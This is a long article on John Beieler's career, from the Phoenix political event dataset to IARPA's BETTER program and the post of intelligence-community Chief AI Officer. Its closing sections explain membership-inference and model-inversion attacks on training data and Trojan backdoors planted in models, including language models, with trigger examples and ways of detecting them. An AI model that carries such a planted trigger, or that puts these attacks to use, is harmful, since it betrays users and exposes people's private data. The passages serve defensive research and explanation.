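# John Beieler: from political event data to first Chief AI Officer of the US intelligence community

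## His career in outline and the institutions he worked for

John Beieler is a political scientist who in 2024 became the first Chief AI Officer of the US intelligence community (IC), the 18 government organizations that do the country's intelligence work. In that post he coordinated artificial intelligence across the community, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). He began by writing software that turns news reports into event data, which are records of who did what to whom, and when, in politics. One product was Phoenix, a dataset updated daily, which he described in *Creating a Real-Time, Reproducible Event Dataset* (Beieler, 2016) while at Johns Hopkins University. Since September 2024 he has run a University of Maryland laboratory that the Defense Department sponsors.

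Most of the biographical facts come from organizations that employed him. The fullest outline is *John Beieler, PhD*, his staff biography at the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), where he now works. The University of Maryland Division of Research's *John Beieler* is nearly the same text. *Dr. John Beieler*, a profile from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an association for people who work in the field, shares much of the wording, so the three count for little more than one source. The other main account is the University of Maryland's press release on his hiring, *John Beieler Named Executive Director of UMD’s Applied Research Laboratory* (2024). Employers are usually reliable enough on bare dates, but ARLIS's claim that he played a "crucial" part in establishing AI assurance and security as a field within the intelligence community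 is a laboratory's opinion of its own director.

The table's dates from 2019 onward come mainly from the university's release. Those for 2016 to 2019 come from *John Beieler*, a speaker profile by the Potomac Officers Club, which holds events on government contracting.

| Dates | Post or degree | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| No year in any biography | BA in political science | Louisiana State University |
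| At Penn State by spring 2013; still a doctoral student in September 2014 | MA and PhD in political science | Pennsylvania State University |
| Some time before December 2016 | Data scientist | Caerus Associates |
| 2016–2017 | Research scientist | Johns Hopkins Human Language Technology Center of Excellence |
| 2017–2019 | Program manager | Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) |
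| Selection in June 2019, service from July 2019 | Director of Science and Technology | Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) |
| From June 2023 | Assistant Director of National Intelligence for Science and Technology | ODNI |
| Public confirmation on 4 April 2024 | Chief AI Officer | ODNI |
| From 23 September 2024 | Executive Director | ARLIS, University of Maryland |

### Penn State, Caerus and Johns Hopkins

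None of the biographies gives the year of Beieler's doctorate, but Penn State records narrow it down. IGERT, a National Science Foundation program for interdisciplinary doctoral training, named him to the 2013–2015 cohort of its Big Data Social Science traineeship. The other five students in the cohort came from statistics, sociology and demography, human development, and geography. Burt Monroe, a Penn State political scientist, later told the National Academies in *A Social Scientific Approach to Data Science* (2018) that students typically held the two-year traineeship in the second and third years of the PhD, so Beieler probably arrived in about 2012. That fits with IGERT's *Event data analysis*, which places him in a new Penn State course on event data in spring 2013.

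On his student website, Beieler listed international conflict, terrorism and substate violence as his subjects. His projects included forecasting international events from event data and using network analysis to find out why states sponsor terrorism. He also enjoyed writing software to examine data, "or just make life easier for myself and others."

Evidence of Beieler's software work also appears outside his employers' pages. Philip Schrodt, a professor at Penn State until 2013, had been writing programs that code political events since the early 1990s. His *Vita* (Schrodt, 2016) lists a 2013 conference paper on forecasting, written with Beieler and six others, and a 2014 paper on open-source event coding, written with Beieler and Muhammed Idris.

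At BDSS IGERT's *Speed Dating/Matchmaking Event* (2014), on 19 September, Beieler was still a PhD student. If he had finished his doctorate by the time he became a research scientist at Johns Hopkins in 2016, he most likely received it in 2015 or 2016, but this is a guess.

The dates of Beieler's time at Caerus Associates, a private firm, are even less clear. In a note to the Phoenix paper of December 2016, he wrote that he had done some of the work while at Caerus, so he was there before that month, but it is unclear for how long. DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, funded parts of the software. The University of Maryland mentions only a job as a data scientist in industry supporting Defense Department research, presumably the one at Caerus. He may have worked there before he finished his degree. Monroe explained that trainees spent two summers away from the university,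 generally at least one of them in a nonacademic setting. A firm like Caerus would have qualified, but no record links the job to those summers.

Only the Potomac Officers Club gives years for his time at Johns Hopkins, and they agree with the affiliation on the Phoenix paper. (Its profile lists his Louisiana State degree as a BS, while the university lists a BA and ARLIS just calls it a bachelor's.) The center that employed him specialized in human language technology, meaning software that processes speech and text, and his own research was moving the same way. In September 2016, *Generating Politically-Relevant Event Data* (Beieler, 2016) proposed that the field shift from programs that parse a sentence's grammar to neural networks that learn to classify it. By then he was doing machine learning research and applying it to political science, and he would soon be funding others to do this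 kind of work.

### What the Director of National Intelligence can and cannot order

Every government post Beieler held, from 2017 to 2024, was in ODNI. The IC is a loose group of 18 members. Some are large organizations, such as the CIA and the NSA, and others are intelligence offices inside departments with a different main purpose, such as the State Department and the Treasury. The NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency belong to the Defense Department and answer to its secretary. Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to get these organizations to work together, but the same law left the heads of the departments with their existing legal responsibilities.

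The director's powers reflect that compromise. According to ODNI's *Leadership*, the director heads the IC, is the president's principal adviser on intelligence, integrates the members' activities, and must ensure that they all comply with the Constitution and the law. The most concrete power is over money, because the director oversees the National Intelligence Program, which has its own budget. ODNI's chief financial officer defends that budget before Congress and the White House's Office of Management and Budget.

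ODNI can also write rules. In the summer of 2024, Beieler told The Washington Times (2024) about a planned AI directive that would require IC members to test their systems thoroughly and document them. He expected it to last regardless of who ran the government the following year. Such a directive sets a standard for the agencies, which do the testing themselves.

ODNI does not have day-to-day command of the other intelligence agencies. An NSA engineer, for example, has a boss at the NSA. Much of ODNI's work therefore goes through committees whose members work for other agencies. Federal News Network reported that Beieler, in his AI post, led a council of chief AI officers from all 18 organizations, which reported directly to Avril Haines, then the director. Such a council can agree on common practice with the director's backing, but its members return to agencies with their own leaders and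 systems. Descriptions of his job as "coordinating" therefore don't imply that he ran the other agencies' AI work.

### IARPA's place inside ODNI

Beieler's first government job was at IARPA, the intelligence community's counterpart to DARPA and the part of ODNI that pays outside teams to do high-risk research. Program managers there design research programs, select the outside teams and judge their results. Beieler created two programs, BETTER and SAILS. He directed funding and chose technical questions, but had no authority over how the CIA or the NSA used the results.

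Accounts differ on how long he worked for ODNI because IARPA is part of it. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, dated his arrival at ODNI to 2017, when he became a program manager at IARPA. CDO Magazine's *Leadership Moves* also counts his time at IARPA, giving him nearly seven years at ODNI when he was appointed Chief AI Officer, which would put his start somewhat later than April 2017. The University of Maryland instead places the IARPA job "prior to his work at ODNI", as if he had changed employers in 2019. MeriTalk is right about the formal structure, but the university presumably meant the director's headquarters staff, which he joined in 2019 and where he spent about five years.

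### The dates of his ODNI titles

In mid-2019 Beieler became ODNI's director of science and technology. ARLIS says he was selected in June, and the University of Maryland says he served from July. Both can be right, since officials are often chosen some weeks before they start.

It is harder to tell when he became assistant director. ARLIS writes in its biography that he "served concurrently" as assistant director and as director, "a role he was selected for in June 2019," which could fairly be read to mean that he held both titles from 2019. The University of Maryland dates his promotion to assistant director to June 2023, and in 2024 MeriTalk described assistant director as his current role and director as an earlier one. The 2023 date is better because it is the only one given for the higher title by itself. It is less clear whether he gave up the directorship then. ARLIS's "concurrently"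 suggests that he kept it, and holding both would not be unusual. Allison Curran, for example, is now ODNI's deputy director for policy and capabilities, its director for science and technology, and its Chief AI Officer.

Beieler's appointment as Chief AI Officer is usually dated to April 2024, which is when the public learned of it. He confirmed it on 4 April at an Intelligence and National Security Alliance event, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI’s John Beieler Assumes Chief AI Officer Role*. Federal News Network reports that he also said there that the council of AI chiefs had been meeting every two weeks for two months, which puts its first meetings at about the start of February.

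MeriTalk noted that the appointment came a week after the Office of Management and Budget ordered every federal agency to name a chief AI officer within 60 days. That order may have prompted the announcement, but it cannot explain the start of the work, because the council was already active before the order came out.

He was the publicly acknowledged Chief AI Officer for less than six months, compared with roughly five years in charge of science and technology. The university announced his next job on 27 June 2024, less than three months after the speech, and he was due to start in Maryland on 23 September. The Washington Times still described him as the intelligence community's AI chief on 1 August. According to ARLIS, he was a career member of the Senior National Intelligence Service, ODNI's senior civil service. He was therefore not a political appointee, and he worked at ODNI under both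 the first Trump administration and the Biden administration.

### University affiliated research centers

The laboratory he moved to, ARLIS, is a university affiliated research center, or UARC. Such a center is part of a university but has a standing relationship with a government sponsor and exists largely to do that sponsor's research. The University of Maryland counts 15 UARCs designated by the Defense Department, and ARLIS is the only one for intelligence and national security. It dates from 2018, and its sponsor is the office of the under secretary of defense for intelligence and security, the Pentagon's senior intelligence official.

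An IARPA program manager picks teams for one program, and the relationship can end when the program does. A UARC's sponsor keeps the same laboratory for many years, so people who know the sponsor's problems are available when a new one comes up. In May 2024 the Defense Department awarded the university the largest research contract in the university's history, to support ARLIS. The contract allows up to $500 million in spending, but the actual total may be much less.

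## Turning news reports into political event data

Most of Beieler's work before he joined the government was on event data. An event dataset is a table in which each row records an event's source (who), action (did what), target (to whom) and date. Charles McClelland and Edward Azar started the first of these datasets in the 1960s and 1970s, when people read newspapers and coded the events by hand. According to slides from Parus Analytics, Philip Schrodt's firm, the purpose was and still is to forecast crises.

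Political scientists more often use data with one row per country per month or year. Beieler argued that event data suits forecasting better because forecasters can model a conflict from day to day. Daily updates also let analysts watch a crisis on a dashboard as it unfolds.

### From a sentence to a code

Most event coders of the time used CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), a coding scheme that Schrodt developed with Deborah Gerner and others. It has 20 top-level types of political action, such as making a statement or protesting, and more than 200 types in all. Take an invented sentence: "Thousands of Egyptians rallied in Cairo on Sunday to demand that the president resign." An event coder should turn it into something like this:

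| Field | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Source | EGY, perhaps with CVL added | Egypt, civilians |
| Action | 1411 | Demonstrate or rally for leadership change |
| Target | EGYGOV | Government of Egypt |
| QuadClass | 4 | Material conflict |

The action code gets more specific with each digit. Codes for all protests start with 14, those for demonstrations and rallies start with 141, and 1411 is a rally for a change of leader. QuadClass is much coarser, and only sorts events as verbal or material and as cooperation or conflict. That may be enough for many purposes. Beieler cited a 2006 study of the Balkans in which Schrodt made accurate forecasts with categories this broad.

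The classes are partly a matter of judgment. Earlier versions of QuadClass grouped the 20 CAMEO types in numerical order. For Phoenix, Beieler reassigned several types by meaning and put public statements and appeals into a new neutral class, numbered 0. He counted all protest as material conflict, but the protest category can also include one government complaining about another, so a verbal complaint may be classed with an air strike. A count of "material conflict" in Phoenix is therefore not directly comparable with one from an older dataset.

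These are counts of reported events, which can be higher or lower than the number of real events. A rally that no journalist covers leaves no record. Beieler pointed out that a single meeting of three actors typically produces nine events, because the coder records the various pairings separately. The counts also depend on the choice of news sources. One network of websites, World News, supplied about a third of the events in Phoenix.

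### The 2013 protest map

Beieler had to explain this difference to a large audience in 2013, while he was a doctoral student. GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, was released that April, with data going back to 1979. It built on Schrodt's work. Kalev Leetaru, who took up the project as a graduate student at the University of Illinois, built the system that expanded it to tens of thousands of news sources. According to Penn State, the database was 85 gigabytes, with 57 fields for each event. Beieler used a cluster of computers to extract the protests and mapped them with a fellow trainee, Josh Stevens.

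In *Prediction and Data Availability*, a later blog post, Beieler called GDELT "messy and noisy" and warned of many false positives, meaning recorded events that did not happen. He thought it probably missed fewer real events than other datasets did. His first map covered only the first half of 2013 and left out the United States, which had so many recorded protests that it distracted from everywhere else. After The Guardian picked it up, Beieler added explanations for newcomers. A count of 60 meant 60 separate protest events at a place, regardless of their size, and Russia objecting to an American policy also counted as a protest.

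The animated map that followed ran from 1979 to June 2013. In *Animated Protest Mapping*, Beieler included a place only in months when it had at least ten recorded events, to keep the file manageable. He admitted that the cutoff was arbitrary but thought it reasonable, given that the highest count was 3,746, for Cairo in February 2011. But if a town has the same amount of protest every year and better news coverage raises its recorded events from four a month to twelve, the cutoff makes it look as if protest had just broken out there.

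Kansas was one of the busiest places on the map in the 1980s, and Beieler told Penn State that people often asked about it. When a report placed a protest in a country without naming a city, GDELT put it at the country's geographic center, which for the United States is in Kansas. In his notes on the first map, Beieler reasoned that even 10 million misplaced events would be an error rate of only about 3%, since GDELT held more than 300 million. But even a tiny share of errors can create a false hotspot if they all land on the same spot.

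The most serious problem was that GDELT recorded exponentially more events of every kind over time, because more news was available in digital form. Beieler warned readers not to mistake this growth for a rise in protest. In preliminary work he had not yet released, protest stayed a roughly constant share of all events.

Most of the headlines did not reflect this. The GDELT Project's *Mapping a Quarter Century of Protests Using GDELT* lists coverage in Foreign Policy, Slate and the National Journal. Foreign Policy's headline, reproduced in beSpacific's *Mapped*, included thephrase "Every Protest on the Planet Since 1979", although the article itself referred more carefully to protests recorded in GDELT. Mic's *This Mind-Blowing Map Shows Every Protest Since 1979* quoted several of Beieler's cautions but left out the one about growth, and reported "a huge spike in the last few months." Truthdig's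 *A Geography of Dissent In Time* described a flood of resistance since the late 1990s. io9's *An Interactive Timeline of Every Protest on the Earth Since 1979* had a similar headline but was the exception in printing Beieler's warning at length.

Beieler shares some of the blame, because he had a fix available. In an earlier blog post on protest during Ramadan, he had plotted protests as a percentage of each month's events to allow for changes in reporting. The animated map used raw counts, and people look at a map before they read the notes. The GDELT team later made its own protest map, described in *Mapping Global Protest Trends 1979-2019 Through One Billion News Articles*. For each country and year, it divided the number of articles on protest by the number of articles on all events in that country and year.

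### How Phoenix worked

GDELT soon ran into trouble of another kind. Two University of Illinois faculty members questioned its rights to its data and software. By the project's own account, in GDELT Project's *GDELT has a new home!*, a university panel could not conclude that it rested on misappropriated material. Phoenix, whose data begin in June 2014, was a more open project from the start. Beieler wanted other researchers to be able to see every step and repeat it. The steps were these:

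1. Every hour, a program checked about 450 English-language news sites for new stories. It followed the links in their RSS feeds, removed menus and advertisements, and saved the text in a database.
2. CoreNLP, a software package from Stanford University, parsed each sentence. It labeled the parts of speech, grouped the words into noun and verb phrases, and worked out how the phrases fit together.
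3. PETRARCH, the event coder, looked up the noun phrases in a dictionary of actors and the verb phrases in a dictionary of actions. For the Cairo sentence, it would need entries for "Egyptians", for the president and for rallying to demand a resignation.
4. The software added the QuadClass, tags for issues such as terrorism, and links to the original stories.
5. New events came out once a day, about 2,200 of them on average.

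Beieler chose a fixed list of sites over two alternatives. Google News would have given him no control over which stories he collected, and a program that crawled the web on its own would have needed a team of engineers to maintain it.

Finding where an event happened was harder, and the version of Phoenix that Beieler described did not fully solve the problem. His example was a sentence in which President Obama, speaking from the Rose Garden, denounces Russian actions in Syria. The sentence mentions or implies three places, and he thought the event should probably be given no location.

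The parser was the main technical change. TABARI, Schrodt's previous event coder, mostly matched patterns of words and did only a shallow analysis of grammar. Parus Analytics' *PETRARCH* (2014) explains that TABARI could get the right answer for the wrong reason, for instance by treating a noun as a verb. PETRARCH accepted only real verbs, so it was more conservative, which mattered because policymakers had begun to take an interest in event data and were worried about false positives. Dictionaries were still needed to distinguish a general attacking a town from a senator attacking a budget, because "attack" is a verb in both cases.

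Phoenix was a team effort. Schrodt supplied TABARI and much of CAMEO, and Beieler said he aimed to carry out most of the improvements that Schrodt had proposed in a 2012 article. Parus Analytics credits Beieler with much of the work on the near-real-time pipeline and Andy Halterman with substantial work on the dictionary. Clayton Norris described the algorithm of PETRARCH2, the next version, which made fuller use of sentence structure. It could combine two verbs, such as "intend" and "aid", into a code that neither would produce alone. The Open Event Data Alliance, a group that developed open tools for event data, maintained the software and gave every program and dictionary a version number so that users could report which versions they had used.

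Beieler also worked on tools that made the system easier to install. EL:DIABLO set up the whole pipeline in a virtual machine. Another tool, hypnos, packaged just the parser and the event coder for people who already had texts. Its code was stored under Caerus Associates' name, which makes it the most identifiable product of his time at that firm.

### What it cost and how far to trust it

Parsing slowed the process. Beieler reported that TABARI could process more than 10,000 sentences a second, while PETRARCH managed about 100 and CoreNLP somewhat fewer. Parus Analytics reported only 1,000 to 2,000 for TABARI and about 150 for PETRARCH, so PETRARCH was somewhere between 10 and 100 times slower than TABARI. In 2014 CoreNLP was the main bottleneck, at 2 to 5 sentences a second, until a new version sped it up. Even so, a batch of 3.6 million stories took Beieler about four days. This speed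 was tolerable for a daily feed, but one ordinary computer could not keep up with the feed.

The dictionaries were a bigger weakness, because PETRARCH could not code an actor they did not list. When the Islamic State of Iraq and the Levant (ISIL) became a major force in the Middle East, no event data project had it in its dictionary. After the team added the group and its leaders, the number of events coded in the affected countries nearly doubled, which anyone looking only at the totals could have mistaken for a sudden escalation. People had to write such entries by hand, and Beieler complained that funders found this dull work unappealing. He also noted that the dictionaries put many events in the "fight" category by default, which must have inflated the count of violent events.

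As a first check on quality, he looked at the data for Syria. The main actors were the expected ones, including the Syrian government, Russia, the United States and ISIL, and material conflict made up a larger share of events than in the data as a whole. This shows that the data had no major faults, but not that the individual events happened or were coded correctly.

He then compared Phoenix with ICEWS, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, which drew on about 300 commercial publishers. Its event coder belonged to BBN, a contractor that had published little about how the coder worked. The two datasets produced similar numbers of events overall, but their daily totals had a correlation of only .31, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. The correlation rose to .49 when he excluded days on which Phoenix had fewer than 1,000 events, many of which were probably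 caused by server failures or bugs.

Beieler concluded that the statistical signal in the two series was "not largely different." That seems generous, because a correlation of .49 means that they share only about a quarter of their day-to-day variation, and some of that may reflect there being less news on weekends. Daily totals also do not show whether the two systems found the same events. When he broke the totals down by QuadClass, the broad trends looked alike, but verbal cooperation and material conflict differed noticeably because the designers of the two coders had interpreted CAMEO differently.

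To say which was more accurate, he would have needed ground truth, a reliable list of what really happened. Other researchers had tested ICEWS and GDELT against records from an IARPA program called Open Source Indicators, but those records were not public. *Introducing ICBe* later made some progress on this problem. It presents a dataset drawn from detailed histories of international crises, and methods for measuring how many events a dataset misses and how precisely it describes the ones it includes.

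The Phoenix paper's event counts are also inconsistent. It reports 254,060 events over 102 days, or about 2,500 a day, but gives the daily average as 2,200. Its charts cover more than two years, and one has an axis running to 900,000 events for a single QuadClass. At 2,200 events a day, two years would produce about 1.6 million events, which fits the charts much better. The 254,060 figure is probably left over from an earlier draft.

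Beieler calls the paper a chapter and refers to "this dissertation", but doesn't give its title or year. He dates the writing to fall 2016, so he had probably not finished his doctorate in 2015. Late 2016 or later is a better guess.

### Replacing the dictionaries with neural networks

At Johns Hopkins, Beieler tried to code events without the dictionaries. In the DARPA-funded paper he presented at a workshop in Austin in November 2016, he trained neural networks to assign each sentence to one of the four original QuadClasses. This dropped the fine detail of CAMEO, but the networks learned from examples instead of using a list of verb phrases, and the method could in principle work in any language, while every event dataset then available relied on English text.

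He needed thousands of labeled sentences, so he ran PETRARCH2 over English news and got 49,296. For Arabic, he used a collection of English sentences matched with their Arabic translations. If PETRARCH2 labeled an English sentence as material conflict, its Arabic translation got the same label. This produced 11,466 labeled Arabic sentences. For a third test, he used software to translate the same Arabic sentences into English, although the paper lists only 3,931 sentences in this set.

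Beieler compared two kinds of convolutional network, a design in which small filters slide along the text and learn to detect useful patterns. The word model's filters covered three, four or five words at a time. It represented the meaning of each word with a list of numbers learned beforehand from other text. The character model started from individual letters, and its filters first covered seven characters at a time. It had to learn on its own which strings of letters mattered.

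| Input | Word model accuracy | Character model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | .85 | .94 |
| Arabic | .25 | .93 |
| Arabic translated into English by software | .60 | Not reported |

The word model's .25 on Arabic is no better than guessing among four equally common classes. Beieler attributed this to the difficulty of splitting Arabic into words and to the many forms a word can take. An Arabic word often includes what English would write as a separate "and", "the" or "his", so a model that treats each form as a different word has too few examples of most forms to learn much about them. The character model can recognize the part these forms share.

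However, these scores measure agreement with PETRARCH2, which supplied the labels. If PETRARCH2 miscoded a senator's verbal attack as a physical one, a network got credit only if it repeated the error. An accuracy of .94 therefore means that the network matched PETRARCH2's labels 94% of the time, and nobody had checked how often those labels were right.

The task was also easier than real event coding. The networks had to assign each sentence to one of four classes, with no class for sentences that contained no political event, though these make up much of the news. As Beieler acknowledged, the networks also did not identify the source or target. He did not explain how he divided the sentences between training and testing, so it is hard to know how well the networks would do on new material.

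The paper's most interesting result is that a network with no Arabic dictionary learned to sort Arabic sentences almost exactly as PETRARCH2 had sorted their English translations. Researchers could therefore apply a coding scheme to a new language without spending years on a dictionary, although any errors in the original coding would carry over. Beieler remained interested in the problem at IARPA, where his BETTER program also sought to extract who did what to whom.

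### Event data after Phoenix

The field has since moved in the direction he proposed, away from hand-built dictionaries and toward language models. One newer system, NGEC, uses recent advances in language processing and a different coding scheme, PLOVER, to produce POLECAT, a global dataset updated in near real time. Phoenix is now mainly a historical archive. *Cline Center Historical Phoenix Event Data* (Althaus, Bajjalieh and colleagues, 2020) contains 8.2 million events extracted with PETRARCH2 from 21.2 million news stories, covering 1945 to 2019. Researchers can still download the data from the Illinois Data Bank (2019). The entry was updated in January 2026, but the newest release dates from May 2020. For real-time data, Althaus and colleagues refer readers to a site at the University of Texas at Dallas.

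## Designing research programs at IARPA

At IARPA, Beieler commissioned research from other people instead of doing it himself. IARPA chooses program managers partly for their idea for a new program, according to a job notice on USAJOBS, the federal government's hiring site. Managers must also answer a set of questions that George Heilmeier wrote as director of DARPA. IARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists these questions, which include what is new about the approach, what difference success would make, what the work would cost, and what its "mid-term and final exams" would be.

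The manager then usually presents the plan to possible bidders at a proposers' day. As MeriTalk explained, this typically comes before the formal call for proposals, known as a broad agency announcement. Universities and companies propose their own methods, the manager picks several teams, and independent testers compare their results. IARPA's *Our Program Managers* says that managers also set the milestones, handle the money and serve for limited terms, since a typical program lasts three to five years. Beieler stayed for only about two years.

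### BETTER: finding events in foreign news

Beieler designed Better Extraction from Text Towards Enhanced Retrieval (BETTER) for analysts who read only English but need to search large collections of foreign news. Carl Rubino, who managed the program once it was running, compared its goal to "a document recommender system that works across languages" in ODNI's *IARPA Launches “BETTER” Program to Improve Information Extraction for Analysts* (2019).

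An analyst would give the system a few English documents as examples, and it would look for documents on similar events in other languages. *An Interactive Query Generation Assistant using LLM-based Prompt Modification and User Feedback* (2023) calls this "query by example." Someone with three English reports on bribery in port contracts might get back Korean reports on similar cases, including some that never use the Korean word for bribery. To do this well, the system has to recognize who did what to whom, as an event coder does. IARPA tested that skill at three levels of detail:

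| Level | What a system had to find |
|---|---|
| Abstract | Any change in the world or in someone's mind, with whoever or whatever caused it and was affected by it |
| Basic | Events of specific types: 69 types in the first phase, 92 in the second and 114 in the third |
| Granular | Detailed descriptions of six kinds of complex event, such as protests, epidemics and corruption |

The type counts come from *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection* (2023) and, for the last phase, *Granting GPT-4 License and Opportunity* (2024).

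The Abstract level drew partly on Beieler's own research. Systems had to give each event a QuadClass, and *The IARPA BETTER Program Abstract Task* (Rubino and McKinnon, 2022) cites Beieler's 2016 paper for the argument that such simple classes can substitute for much of CAMEO. But it replaces cooperation and conflict with "helpful" and "harmful", judged by the event's effect on people or things, so the scheme also works outside politics. For example, an earthquake that injures a farmer is material and harmful, even though it involves no conflict.

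Annotators also marked events that had not happened, such as the vote in "I will not vote for that candidate." This is reasonable for teaching software to recognize events in a sentence, but anyone using the software's output to count real events would first have to remove the ones that had not happened.

### Why the training data were only in English

For the first Abstract test, the teams received about 5,000 English sentences containing 15,416 labeled events. For the Basic level, they received 732 annotated English news stories over the whole program. They got no training data in the test languages, which were Arabic in the first phase, Persian in the second, and later Russian, Chinese and Korean. IARPA kept each phase's languages secret until the phase began. It also barred the teams from using foreign-language experts, except in the tests that involved human feedback.

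IARPA's rules were meant to reward methods that could move quickly to a new language or subject. An agency that suddenly needs to follow news in Persian cannot wait for people to label thousands of Persian sentences. A team therefore could not win by labeling sentences in one language, because that would leave the next language as hard as before.

A system can learn from English alone if it starts from a language model trained on ordinary text in many languages. Such a model tends to represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, whatever the language, so teaching it to find attacks in English also teaches it, less reliably, to find them in Arabic. *Granting GPT-4 License and Opportunity* describes an effective BETTER system of this kind, built on the model XLM-RoBERTa. In his 2016 experiment, Beieler still needed Arabic translations of his labeled English sentences.

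BETTER also had more trustworthy labels than that experiment, in which the "correct" answers came from another program. Two people labeled each sentence in the Abstract data, and a third settled any disagreement. The main score was also demanding. *Everything Is All It Takes* (2021) explains that the testers multiplied a score for finding the events by a score for finding who caused them and whom they affected. Each was an F1 score, which is high only if a system finds most of the right answers and adds few wrong ones. A system that scored .80 for events and .70 for participants would get .56 overall.

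People gave feedback at the search stage. In its call for proposals, summarized in Intelligence Community News' *IARPA seeks proposals for BETTER program*, IARPA asked for systems that could use people's judgments of whether the extracted information was accurate and the retrieved documents were relevant. For example, if an analyst accepted a report on a dock strike and rejected one on port fees, the system could move other strike reports up the list. Each phase included one search test with this kind of feedback.

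### What Beieler did for BETTER

IARPA's *BETTER*, the program's official page, supplies most of the dates below.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 March 2018 | Proposers' day |
| 6 July 2018 | Call for proposals |
| 28 September 2018 | Deadline for proposals |
| June–July 2019 | Beieler's selection for, and move to, his next ODNI post |
| 1 October 2019 | Start of the program |
| 6 November 2019 | Public announcement, with Rubino as program manager |
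| 31 March 2023 | End of the program |

Beieler can take credit for the design. Rubino and McKinnon list him as the author of the 2018 call, and IARPA's *Better Extraction from Text Towards Enhanced Retrieval (BETTER)*, a notice dated 5 September 2018, names him as the contact. The call already included the English-only training data, the combination of extraction with search, and the human feedback. IARPA had planned to start in January 2019, but a nine-month delay meant that he left before the research began. Rubino managed the research.

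Raytheon BBN, Brown University, Johns Hopkins University and the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute led the teams, but it is less clear whether Beieler chose them. One small clue is the number of a BETTER contract, 2019-19051600006, which supported *MEE* (2022), a multilingual dataset of events. The digits after the hyphen seem to begin with a date, 16 May 2019. The number of a later IARPA contract, acknowledged in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), follows the same pattern. If this reading is right, IARPA had chosen at least one team while Beieler was still there, and he probably had a say in the choice.

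BETTER's most lasting public product is its test data. Its annotators came from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, and from ARLIS, the laboratory Beieler now directs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) judged which documents were relevant to each search. *The BETTER Cross-Language Information Retrieval Datasets* (Soboroff, 2023) describes the resulting collections, which are free for other researchers to use.

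BETTER's datasets are still useful for testing much newer systems. *Do not be greedy, Think Twice* (2026) used the Granular data to test large language models without any training examples, and found its documents longer and its event descriptions much more complex than those of MUC-4, a standard test from 1992. The data's continued usefulness is a good result for a research program, but it does not show that intelligence analysts found information any faster, which was IARPA's goal for BETTER.

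### SAILS: keeping training data private

IARPA wanted Beieler's other program, Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems (SAILS), to produce defenses against two kinds of attack on the privacy of training data. Organizations were increasingly training AI models on sensitive data, and an outsider could sometimes use a finished model to learn about that data.

Model inversion tries to reconstruct what the training data looked like, for example by recovering a recognizable face from a facial recognition model. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) points out that model inversion produces at best an average of everything the model puts in one category, so it does not usually recover an actual training photograph. But in facial recognition each category may be one person, so even an average can reveal what someone looks like.

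Membership inference tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Suppose an HIV clinic trains a model on its patients' records to predict who will respond to a drug. The model has partly memorized those records, so it is more confident about them:

| Record | In the training data? | Model's confidence in its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | Yes | 99% |
| Patient B | Yes | 97% |
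| Person C | No | 82% |
| Person D | No | 74% |

An outsider who already has Maria's medical record enters it into the model and gets a confidence of 98%. The outsider can guess that Maria was a patient at the clinic, and therefore has HIV, although the model never output any of anyone's file. The guess could be wrong, because a model may also give very high confidence for an easy case that wasn't in its training data.

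The clinic could make this harder by hiding the confidence figures, but that would not stop someone who had a copy of the model. IARPA wanted defenses against both "black box" attacks, in which the attacker knows very little about the model, and "white box" attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about it. The defenses also had to leave the model accurate and fast, which is difficult because a model that retains less about individual records may make worse predictions.

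IARPA posted a draft call on 11 December 2018, asked for comments by the end of January, and held the proposers' day on 26 February 2019. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program* gives the program's planned dates as November 2019 to December 2021. Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* describes four planned six-month rounds of competition, covering text, face recognition and voice recognition.

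In April 2019 IARPA's director, Stacey Dixon, was still talking about a planned program to stop people from recreating the faces in a training database, as Biometric Update's *IARPA expands research on protecting AI systems from tampering* reported. But there appears to be no public record of a final call, a contract, a research team or a paper that credits SAILS. IARPA's list of managers and their programs from December 2020, more than a year after the planned start, does not include it. The fact sheets IARPA published in 2021 cover BETTER and other programs, but not SAILS.

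IARPA probably never funded SAILS. This may be partly because Beieler left a few months before the planned start, although BETTER continued after he left. The work could instead have gone ahead out of public view, but that would be odd for a program IARPA had already advertised.

Beieler's role in SAILS is harder to confirm than his role in BETTER. Intelligence Community News and Route Fifty did not name a manager, so the main evidence is ARLIS's biography, which praises the "successful creation" of both programs. He was working on related subjects at the time. A week before the draft call, he was the contact for IARPA's *Deep Learning* (2018), a request for information about current research. He may well have designed SAILS, but "successful" is hard to justify for a program with no known results.

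### TrojAI: hidden behavior planted in a model

SAILS shared its proposers' day with Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), which dealt with a different kind of attack. SAILS was concerned with outsiders using a model that works as intended to learn about its makers' data. In a Trojan attack, someone tampers with the model, often during training, so that it misbehaves when a chosen trigger appears. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA announces Proposers’ Day for SAILS, TrojAI* gives the example of a self-driving car whose training data includes a few stop signs with yellow squares on them, labeled as speed limit signs. The car stops normally at stop signs unless someone has put a yellow sticky note on one. Jeff Alstott, not Beieler, managed TrojAI, according to IARPA's 2020 list.

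IARPA issued the call for TrojAI in May 2019, started the program in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways to detect a Trojan. One looks for statistical oddities in the model's internal numbers, which is quick but works poorly on large models. The other works backward to find the trigger. It needs far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitions. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and nobody has found a way to remove a Trojan with certainty without harming the model's normal performance. Large language models are the hardest case, because they accept a huge range of inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Models can also develop similar weaknesses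 by accident, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass, which attackers may also be able to exploit.

### Was Beieler "crucial" to AI security?

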